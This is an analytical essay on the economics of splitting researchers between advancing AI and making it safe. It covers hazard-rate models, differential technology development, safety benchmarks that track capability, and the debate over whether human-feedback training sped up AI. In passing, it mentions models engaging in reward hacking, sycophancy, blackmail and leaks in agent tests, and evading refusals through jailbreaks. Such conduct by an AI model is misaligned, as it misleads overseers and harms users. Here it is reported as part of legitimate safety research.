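# Dividing Researchers Between Advancing a Dangerous Technology and Making It Safe

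## The choice and the quantities that describe it

Dividing researchers between capability and safety is a problem in the economics of technology. It arises when a technology brings benefits but could also cause a catastrophe, and the same small group of trained people is needed both to advance it and to make it safe. Time they spend on one can't be spent on the other. A biologist can devise new ways of editing microbes, or better ways of containing those that laboratories already make. A machine-learning researcher can train a stronger model, or look for ways to stop such a model from acting against its developers' intentions.

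Capability work means research that makes the technology more powerful or useful. Safety work means research that lowers the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe. The safety share is the fraction of a field's researchers who do safety work.

Aschenbrenner's preliminary paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) models the choice in an economy of workers, who make goods, and scientists, who produce ideas. Each scientist adds either to a stock of ideas that lets workers produce more consumption goods or to one that lets them produce more protection. He counts pollution control, non-proliferation treaties and laboratory barriers against the escape of an engineered pathogen as protection. In the model, a catastrophe permanently ends everything of value. Aschenbrenner considers this exact for human extinction and a fair approximation for events such as a war that permanently returns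 the survivors to the Stone Age.

A scientist who does capability work therefore reduces safety in two ways, because she is not doing safety work and her discoveries make the world more dangerous. An earlier model by the economist Charles Jones (2016) included only the first effect. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out, growth in Jones's richer model does no harm in itself and only competes with safety for the same inventors.

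### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Economists borrowed the idea from models of environmental disaster. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, illustrates it with a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is the sum over the twelve months, or 0.12. The survival probability, the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by the end of the year, is e raised to the power of minus 0.12, or about 0.89, which leaves roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

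A probability can also be converted back into a cumulative hazard. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that there is a 75 percent chance people lose control of AI if development runs at full speed through its most dangerous stretch. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Like nearly every hazard figure in this literature, the 75 percent is a judgment rather than a measurement.

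Over long periods, survival depends more on how the hazard changes than on its starting level. At a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, the survival probability falls to 30 percent after ten years and about a quarter of 1 percent after fifty. If the hazard instead starts at that level and declines steadily, halving each year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.17, so the chance of surviving forever is about 84 percent. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a successor to the 2019 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, which rules out any constant hazard, however low.

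### What moves the hazard

Aschenbrenner ties the hazard rate to the two things that scientists and workers produce:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here δ is the hazard rate, C is the output that the technology makes possible, H is the amount of protection, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of the hazard. The argument depends on the exponents, ε and β. A 1 percent rise in output raises the hazard by about ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in protection lowers it by about β percent.

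Suppose, purely for illustration, that ε = 1 and β = 0.5, and that the hazard starts at 0.01 a year with output and protection both at 1.

| Output C | Protection H | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0141 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0100 |

Doubling output doubles the hazard and doubling protection cuts it by 29 percent, so doubling both raises it by 41 percent. Protection must quadruple to offset one doubling of output. If the exponents were swapped, doubling both would cut the hazard by 29 percent.

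The difference ε − β is the scale effect. Aschenbrenner shows how its sign determines what happens to the hazard under a fixed-share rule, where the safety share never changes and output and protection eventually grow at the same rate. If the scale effect is negative, the hazard falls towards zero and civilisation has some chance of lasting. If it is zero, the hazard settles at a constant, which means eventual catastrophe. If it is positive, the hazard grows without limit. He notes that earlier economists had in effect assumed that spending a constant share of output on safety would hold risk constant, which is true only when the scale effect is zero. He also argues for using totals rather than averages, because a nuclear winter depends on the number of warheads, not the number per person.

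Researchers affect the hazard in the formula only indirectly, through the ideas they produce. Because ideas last, a researcher who switches between advancing the technology and making it safe hardly changes the hazard in the first month but affects it for many years. Extra scientists may also hinder one another, and Aschenbrenner lets the flow of new ideas rise with the number of scientists raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of safety scientists increases the safety ideas produced in a year by only about 41 percent.

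The formula is one convenient curve among many. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries two gentler ones, one in which the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and one in which it rises but stays below a ceiling. The choice matters greatly over long spans. If output doubles ten times and protection stays constant, Aschenbrenner's function with ε = 1 multiplies the hazard by 1,024, whereas the logarithmic version adds the same amount with each doubling. The exponents are uncertain too. Gan remarks that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and without that number β is a guess. The function cannot provide forecasts, but it is useful for seeing the direction of effects and what would have to be true for a conclusion to hold.

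### Shares, amounts and where the safety researcher comes from

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 50 of them do safety work, a safety share of 5 percent. If the field grows to 4,000 researchers and the share stays at 5 percent, 200 people do safety work. If the share falls to 2 percent, 80 people do, which is still more than at the start. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report that it is doing more safety work than ever while its safety share shrinks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes the same point about computing power. When the total stock doubles every six months, the amount in a constant 5 percent safety share does too.

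The models differ on whether more safety research brings more protection even when its share stays fixed. Aschenbrenner's function treats protection as an amount, so 200 safety researchers build it up faster than 50 did, even though the number of capability researchers has grown from 950 to 3,800. In Gan's model, the speed of safety learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. At a given level of capability, his laboratory learns no more per month from 5 percent of a stock eight times larger. That seems harsh, but it would suit a field in which bigger models need proportionally bigger safety experiments. Anyone who quotes a safety share as good or bad news relies on one of these assumptions, usually without mentioning it.

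It also matters where an additional safety researcher comes from. In the earlier field of 1,000, safety staff could double from 50 to 100 by moving 50 people from capability work, which would leave 900 there, or by recruiting 50 newcomers, which would leave 950. The safety share would be 10 percent in the first case and 9.5 percent in the second, so the two would look nearly the same in a later headcount.

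The effects still differ. Under the simplifying assumption that output and protection are proportional to the number of people working on each, the exponents in the table imply that adding newcomers lowers the hazard from 0.0100 to 0.0071. Moving people lowers it to 0.0067 and reduces the technology's output by about 5 percent. Most of the gain comes from the extra safety work in either case, because 50 people are a small part of the 950 advancing the technology. The smaller the initial safety share, the less the hazard depends on whether a field moves people or adds them. Moving people slows the technology, whereas adding them takes the newcomers away from whatever they would otherwise have done.

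A laboratory faces much the same choice when it allocates computing power. In Gan's model, it can take extra computing power for safety from capability research, which delays every later advance, or from paying customers, which doesn't change when those advances arrive. Delay in this model gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk, which accrues with time spent at a level, as opposed to transition risk, which accrues with each step up.

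### One hazard at a time

Gan's models contain a single catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Aschenbrenner combines nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and AI into one hazard rate that depends on total output and total protection. In both, the technology's own progress can only increase the danger.

Real technologies affect one another's risks. Sandberg warns in *Differential Technology Development* that AI-supported genomics and laboratory automation may put dangerous biology within reach of many more people, some of them willing to use it unsafely. Solving the problem of losing control over AI would not deal with this danger. AI could also reduce biological risk, for instance by speeding up vaccine design, in which case some work classified as AI capability work in a single-hazard model would be safety work in biology.

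The value of waiting also changes when there are several dangers at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a world that delays only advanced AI. People there remain exposed to advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, without the help a well-behaved AI might have given. The paper concludes that one more year of delay might still reduce total existential risk, but a delay of centuries probably would not. This conclusion rests on a judgment that AI is probably the largest single existential risk.

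Economists model a single hazard mainly because it makes the problem small enough to solve. One hazard function needs two exponents, and one number describes the division of researchers. Three technologies would need three such functions. Progress in each technology could also raise or lower the hazard from the other two, which adds six effects, and almost none of these has been estimated. Because hazard rates from separate sources add together, one can study a single source alone as long as work on it barely changes the others. That assumption is more plausible for a narrow technology such as a new reactor design than for AI, which people can apply to almost anything.

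### The order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to ban outright, since some country or company will build it anyway. People can still influence how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means speeding up work on vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

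The hazard function shows why the order of advances should matter even when the end point is the same. The hazard again starts at 0.01 a year, with ε = 1 and β = 0.5. In one history, protection quadruples at once and output doubles ten years later. In the other, output doubles at once and protection quadruples ten years later. Both histories end the decade with the same output, the same protection and a hazard of 0.01. During the decade, the hazard is 0.005 a year in the first history, which gives about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe over the ten years, and 0.02 a year in the second, which gives about an 18 percent chance.

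Sandberg argues that people could in principle have developed vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. He also distinguishes three kinds of technology worth hurrying. Some modify the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. Others, such as seat belts and airbags, make crashes less deadly without changing the car's basic technology. A third kind, such as solar power, replaces the dangerous thing. He thinks the approach works best where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies whose effects nobody can trace very far.

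The physicist Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that it is often unclear which technologies are protective. Many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme thought that its missile shield, though seemingly defensive, would make a first strike more tempting. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to pursue early, because it could help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class it as protective. He finds the category clear enough for existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials, but doubtful for the long-run effects of new ones, which the term was coined to help with.

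Researchers have since applied the principle within a single technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, recommended that AI safety progress faster than AI capability. Aschenbrenner presents his hazard function as a formal version of Bostrom's idea, in which C represents the dangerous technologies and H the protective ones. This replaces the sequence of many technologies with two quantities, and the safety share determines how fast they grow relative to each other.

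The right share of researchers to assign to safety depends on how much consumption people should give up for a lower hazard, and on how many scientists, as opposed to how much money, safety work can use. Another choice is how fast the technology as a whole should advance. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the growth rate that minimises risk above zero in typical cases, and possibly high, so slower growth is not always safer. The world has no single decision-maker, and Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in remarks quoted in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that Aschenbrenner treats risk policy as one collective decision by the whole world. For AI, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the split between speed and safety depends on market structure, institutions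 and the competitors' resources.

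## Whether safety work and capability work can be told apart

Calculating a safety share means deciding which projects count as safety work, and many AI projects are hard to sort. A method that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers may also make it a better product, and a more capable model may allow safety experiments that nobody could run before.

Two kinds of work are rival when a person doing one is unavailable for the other. They are complementary when progress in one makes people in the other more productive, as cheap gene sequencing helps epidemiologists track outbreaks. They are joint when a single project produces both, and a result the project wasn't aiming for is called a spillover. One project can fit all three descriptions, because rivalry is about who does the work, complementarity is about how much they achieve, and jointness is about what the work produces. In Aschenbrenner's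 model, safety and capability work are only rival.

### Four kinds of AI research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of work that serves both safety and capability. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers with high predicted ratings. Raters can mark down dangerous answers, but they also favour correct, clear and useful ones. The method also needed earlier capability work. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that a 2017 prototype, which used an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up.

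Adversarial robustness means resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects arguments about whether it is a separate subject from capability. One is that tolerating poisons better does not make a person more intelligent, and withstanding attacks does not make a program faster. Another is that if a lack of robustness keeps self-driving cars off the roads, then robustness is a capability, and companies will pursue it for profit. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how much robustness and capability overlap.

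An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and does not change the model. Its effect depends on who uses the result. A regulator can take the result of a cyberattack test as a warning, and a developer can use the same result to decide what to improve. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as an implicit competition.

Interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, draws on the same machine-learning researchers as capability work and needs the models they build. It serves both safety and capability whenever knowing why a network fails leads to a better design. Ren and colleagues did not measure transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

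### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. They tested how easily this could happen by comparing 26 chat models' safety benchmark scores with the models' general capability.

To measure capability, they took 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put the scores on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

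Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, and they treat correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
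| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
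| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The list of safety benchmarks includes GPQA because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. On some others, more capable models did worse.

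Whether robustness improved with general capability depended on the kind of robustness. Image classifiers with better general accuracy also did better on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, with a correlation of 0.98. They tended to do worse against tiny alterations that an attacker calculates, with a correlation of −0.42.

Even the formula can decide the outcome. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it expresses 70 percent confidence. Suppose one model is right 95 percent of the time and always states 80 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent. The second is perfectly calibrated and the first is not. But the Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, adds a term for inaccuracy to the calibration error:

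- first model: (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07
- second model: 0 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The badly calibrated model scores much better. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

They advise safety researchers to leave alone the problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that persist or worsen. That is sensible for benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to measure. But the correlations show only how far a safety score rises as models become more capable, and so how much capability work might improve safety as a by-product. They don't show how much capability a safety researcher adds by working on the problem. Someone who makes an existing model more truthful but no more knowledgeable has caused no spillover, however strongly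 TruthfulQA scores track capability across models.

Ren and colleagues also think that the label "safety" often depends on who did the work, and that papers from safety teams count as safety research by default. Counts of safety researchers have the same problem, as do estimates of the computing power used for safety. Gan notes that the AI company Anthropic estimated the safety share of its research computing, about 6 percent, from best-effort labels covering one week.

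### Later measurements

Better tests can separate some of the qualities that older benchmarks mixed together. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy separately from honesty, which it defines as whether a model under pressure still states what it otherwise gives as true. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities when they have the chance, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' judgments of general quality.

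The results for agents, which are models that act through software tools, are more confusing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Average accuracy over the unsafe and the harmless records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

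AgentHarm, another of the four, scores an agent's safety by how little of a harmful task it completes, regardless of whether it refused. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science, was the safest of 18 models by this measure, perhaps partly because it was unable to complete the tasks. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at ordinary retail tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44).

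Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that judged harmless records well tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. This is a reason for caution about any correlation across a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*.

None of this makes safety work redundant. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. Higher benchmark scores also don't imply that the hazard is shrinking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for known, predefined risks. It points out that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, which was too limited to help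 anyone design a weapon.

The boundary between safety and capability work may also be moving. Safety tests have generally counted refusals of harmful requests, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a shift towards counting helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for instance when a model explains why it can't comply. Good explanations also make the model a better product.

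### The dispute over human feedback

The sharpest disagreement about spillovers concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, a method safety researchers had helped develop. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

Christiano defends that work by describing the field before 2017. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He wanted a working version that people could study and build on. One method that builds on it is debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

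He doubts that the work sped up capability much. He thinks training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers are also a small fraction of the field, and most are not trying to accelerate it. He adds that withholding the method would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would then have been faster and more abrupt.

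In the replies to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter challenged the post at length, crediting human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and equating that impact with $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The two sides were closer than they first seemed, because the commenter was counting all AI investment in 2023, at a guess between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent on that basis. He thought that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would arrive perhaps one to four weeks later. The commenter's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

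Neither side could point to an experiment that isolated the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning on predicted ratings. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but other commenters noted that the successor might also have had different underlying data. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to support the critics. It behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable", and another forum member guessed that Microsoft had built it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone else suspected poor training data, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without the method did not. I would give more weight to a comparison of two products that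 differed only in this step, but nobody offered one.

Another commenter objected that the safety researchers' effort achieved nothing if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, has real effects even when it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Whether others would have developed the method does not settle whether the work did more good than harm. If rivals would have developed it a year later, the safety researchers brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year.

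### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to posing a risk. Researchers could then observe, rather than speculate about, reward hacking, in which a system earns high ratings without doing what the raters wanted. His own experience supports this. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the scale required was off by a factor of about 100. If safety research depends this heavily on model strength, it requires capability work first.

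The same experience also supports the opposite conclusion. Christiano concedes that the best argument against the impact of his early work is that researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. *Safetywashing* reports that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability and that sycophancy got worse. Researchers can study both problems on existing models, with some confidence that neither will disappear by itself.

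Safety researchers who need a frontier model may not have to build it, since companies already train such models for profit and access to one may be enough. The precondition argument justifies extra capability work by safety researchers only if the models they need would otherwise arrive too late to be useful.

One of Christiano's critics argued that in experiments on strong models, the more closely a laboratory demonstration resembles a future dangerous system, the more it must share the sources of that system's capability, so building it advances capability directly. Another doubted that stronger AI would make safety research easier on balance, because an automatic generator of ideas also helps reckless developers.

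### How large a spillover would have to be

This example shows how large a spillover must be to cancel the benefit of safety work. Suppose capability work has an input of 10,000 researcher-equivalents and safety work has 1,000, output is proportional to input, and ε = β. The hazard then depends only on the ratio of capability to protection, which starts at 10. A new safety researcher raises the safety input to 1,001. If she also adds as much to capability as κ average capability researchers, the ratio becomes (10,000 + κ)/1,001. The hazard rises only if κ exceeds 10.

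Even if her by-products matched the full output of a capability researcher (κ = 1), she would still achieve about 90 percent of the hazard reduction she would achieve with no spillover. If she had moved from capability work instead of joining as a newcomer, the threshold would be 11, because her old job would also go undone.

For other values, the threshold is roughly β/ε multiplied by the ratio of capability input to safety input. With ε = 1 and β = 0.5, it falls to 5. With equal exponents and the earlier field of 950 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers, it is 19. Safety work can therefore have larger spillovers and still lower the hazard when it is scarcer relative to capability work. If a laboratory fixes its safety share of computing power in advance, spillovers also change how much delay that share causes.

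The calculation assumes that the new researcher adds a unit of protection. If she only improves a score that larger models would have improved anyway, she adds no protection, and any positive κ raises the hazard.

Most individual projects probably fall far below the threshold, but a few ideas are worth more than ten people's work. Two very likely examples are the transformer, which is the network design behind modern language models, and generative pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text. Neither came out of safety work. Christiano points out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work on pre-training at OpenAI had no connection with alignment.

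Human feedback is the more serious candidate. Christiano's "wild" guess is that his work on it and on early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. In the illustration, 0.3 percent of capability input is 30 units. The threshold is 10 units per unit of protection, so the work still lowered the hazard if it provided more protection than three average safety researchers.

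His critic's numbers imply a much higher threshold. If 2 to 5 percent more investment equals 200 to 500 units of capability, and half of that is due to human feedback, then human feedback accounts for 100 to 250 units. The critic also guessed that this money would speed progress towards general AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, which raises the total to between 300 and 1,250 units. To offset that, human feedback would have to provide as much protection as 30 to 125 safety researchers, or 3 to 12.5 percent of the whole safety field in the illustration. Nobody has measured its protective value well enough to say whether it does. Christiano himself thinks there is a stronger case that safety-minded researchers cause harm by being involved in training language models at all.

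## Why a richer society may accept less risk

How much consumption people should give up for a lower hazard depends partly on how rich they are. Charles Jones (2013) argues in *Life and Growth* that survival becomes more valuable relative to consumption as incomes rise. He begins with a model he calls Russian roulette, in which research usually makes people better off but occasionally kills them.

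### The Russian roulette model

One person is born at the start of each period and lives for one period at most. She inherits enough knowledge to consume an amount c, and her only decision is whether to do research. Research kills her with probability π. Otherwise, it gives her an idea that raises her consumption by a fraction ḡ. If she does no research, she consumes c without risk.

Jones writes u(c) for the utility, or wellbeing, of a period of life with consumption c, and sets the utility of death at zero. Research is then worth (1 − π)·u(c(1 + ḡ)) on average, and stopping is worth u(c). When ḡ is small, utility after a success is roughly u(c) + u′(c)·ḡc, where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. With that approximation, she should do research if

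(1 − π)·u′(c)·ḡc > π·u(c)

The left side is the extra utility from growth times the chance of getting it. The right side is the utility of being alive times the chance of losing it. Dividing both sides by (1 − π)·u′(c)·c gives

ḡ > [π/(1 − π)] · u(c)/(u′(c)c)

The growth rate and the risk are the same in every period, so only the last factor can change the decision. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of a period of life into units of consumption, and dividing again by c gives the value-of-life ratio, which expresses that utility as a multiple of what the person consumes. At a ratio of 4, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about 4 percent of a period's consumption, and at a ratio of 20, about 20 percent. If the ratio rises with income, a richer society should give up a larger share of its consumption for the same reduction in risk.

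### How fast extra consumption loses value

Whether the ratio rises depends on the shape of u(c). Jones uses a standard function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū determines how much better life is than death. The exponent γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value, since a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ percent. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With this function the value-of-life ratio is

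ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ is 1.

Each success raises consumption by the same percentage. If γ is below 1, the utility of that percentage gain keeps growing as people get richer, and in the long run it grows as fast as the utility of life. The ratio therefore settles at 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5. If research is worth the risk at that ratio, it remains so as people keep getting richer.

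At γ = 1, a 2 percent gain always adds the same amount of utility, however rich the person is. But the value of the life she would lose keeps rising as she gets richer, because log c has no upper limit. Eventually any fixed risk outweighs the gain, although this can take a very long time because logarithms grow so slowly.

Above 1, the percentage gain adds less and less utility while the utility of life rises towards its ceiling, ū. An earlier draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2011) illustrates this with someone who already eats sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Eating it for breakfast too would add little, and she would gain more from living extra days. Jones points out that any well-behaved utility function with a ceiling leads to the same result.

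Suppose γ = 2 and ū = 5, research raises consumption by 2 percent, the risk of death is 0.1 percent, and consumption starts at 1. Utility is 5 − 1/c, and the value-of-life ratio is 5c − 1, which starts at 4. Research is worthwhile as long as

0.02 > (0.001/0.999)·(5c − 1)

which holds until 5c − 1 reaches 19.98, or c reaches about 4.2. Comparing 0.999 × (5 − 1/(1.02c)) with 5 − 1/c directly, without the approximation, puts the stopping point at about 4.1. Getting there takes 72 rounds of research, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 93 percent.

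The next table keeps the same growth and risk but varies γ, with ū chosen so that the ratio always starts at 4.

| γ | ū | Ratio at c = 1 | Ratio at c = 10 | Consumption at which research stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | never |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.3 | about 7 million |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 49 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 450 | 2.1 |

Research does stop under log utility, but only after about 800 rounds, and the chance of surviving them is about 45 percent. The probability π can represent a separate risk to each person or a single risk to everyone. If the risk is to everyone and γ is below 1, people keep playing until they lose, which Jones notes will happen with probability one.

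All the danger in this model is transition risk, because a society that stops advancing is perfectly safe. The model also has no research that lowers the risk. Jones acknowledges that growth ends completely only because deaths depend on the economy's growth rate rather than the level of technology. When he lets some scientists work on saving lives, concern for safety slows the growth of consumption without ending it. The rising value-of-life ratio causes both results.

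### How large a gamble on AI is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies the same ratio to AI. He takes $10 million as the value of a statistical life in the United States, meaning the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. That is $250,000 for each of the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6.

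In his first model, society must decide how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. It should stop when the value-of-life ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. Under log utility, the ratio rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher, so society should run the AI for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

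Jones describes his hazard rates as made up, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Under log utility, doubling the hazard from 1 to 2 percent a year lowers the acceptable risk from one in three to zero. At 2 percent, growth divided by hazard is 5, which is below the current ratio of 6, so society should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ.

This model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In the case where this matters most, with utility close to logarithmic, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the added growth means that society should not run the AI at all.

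In Jones's second model, society makes a single decision instead of choosing how long to run the AI. It either adopts the AI permanently, accepting a one-off chance that everyone dies, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
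|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the row for γ = 2, the ceiling on utility, ū, is 7. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, net of births, and mortality adds another 1 percent. If everyone had infinite consumption from today, total discounted utility would be 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth gives 350 − 1/0.04 = 325, so even infinite consumption would add only 25. Growth of 10 percent gives 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The gamble is worthwhile only if the survival probability times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the risk has to be below 4.9 percent.

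Halving mortality changes the 0.02 to 0.015, which raises the ceiling from 350 to about 467. Extinction takes away years of life and lower mortality adds them, so the two are measured in the same units, and the falling value of extra consumption does not affect the comparison. A person who would refuse a 5 percent chance of extinction in exchange for wealth might therefore accept a 25 percent chance in exchange for living to 200 instead of 100.

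By the same arithmetic, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth would fall from 4.9 to 2.4 percent if this society started with twice the consumption, and rise to 10 percent if it started with half. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, Jones says that poor countries may tolerate more risk from AI than the United States because they have more to gain from extra income. He adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. An extinction risk falls on everyone, so neither group could take the risk it prefers without imposing it on others.

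Houlden considers a six-month pause for safety research before society switches on an AI that brings 30 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent a year. The research lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He finds the pause worthwhile only when γ is relatively low, and then only if the planner discounts the future little or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. A high γ makes the planner more cautious, but it also makes the pause less valuable, because a cautious planner would run the AI only briefly and so would have little total risk for safety research to remove.

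### Evidence that the value of life outpaces income

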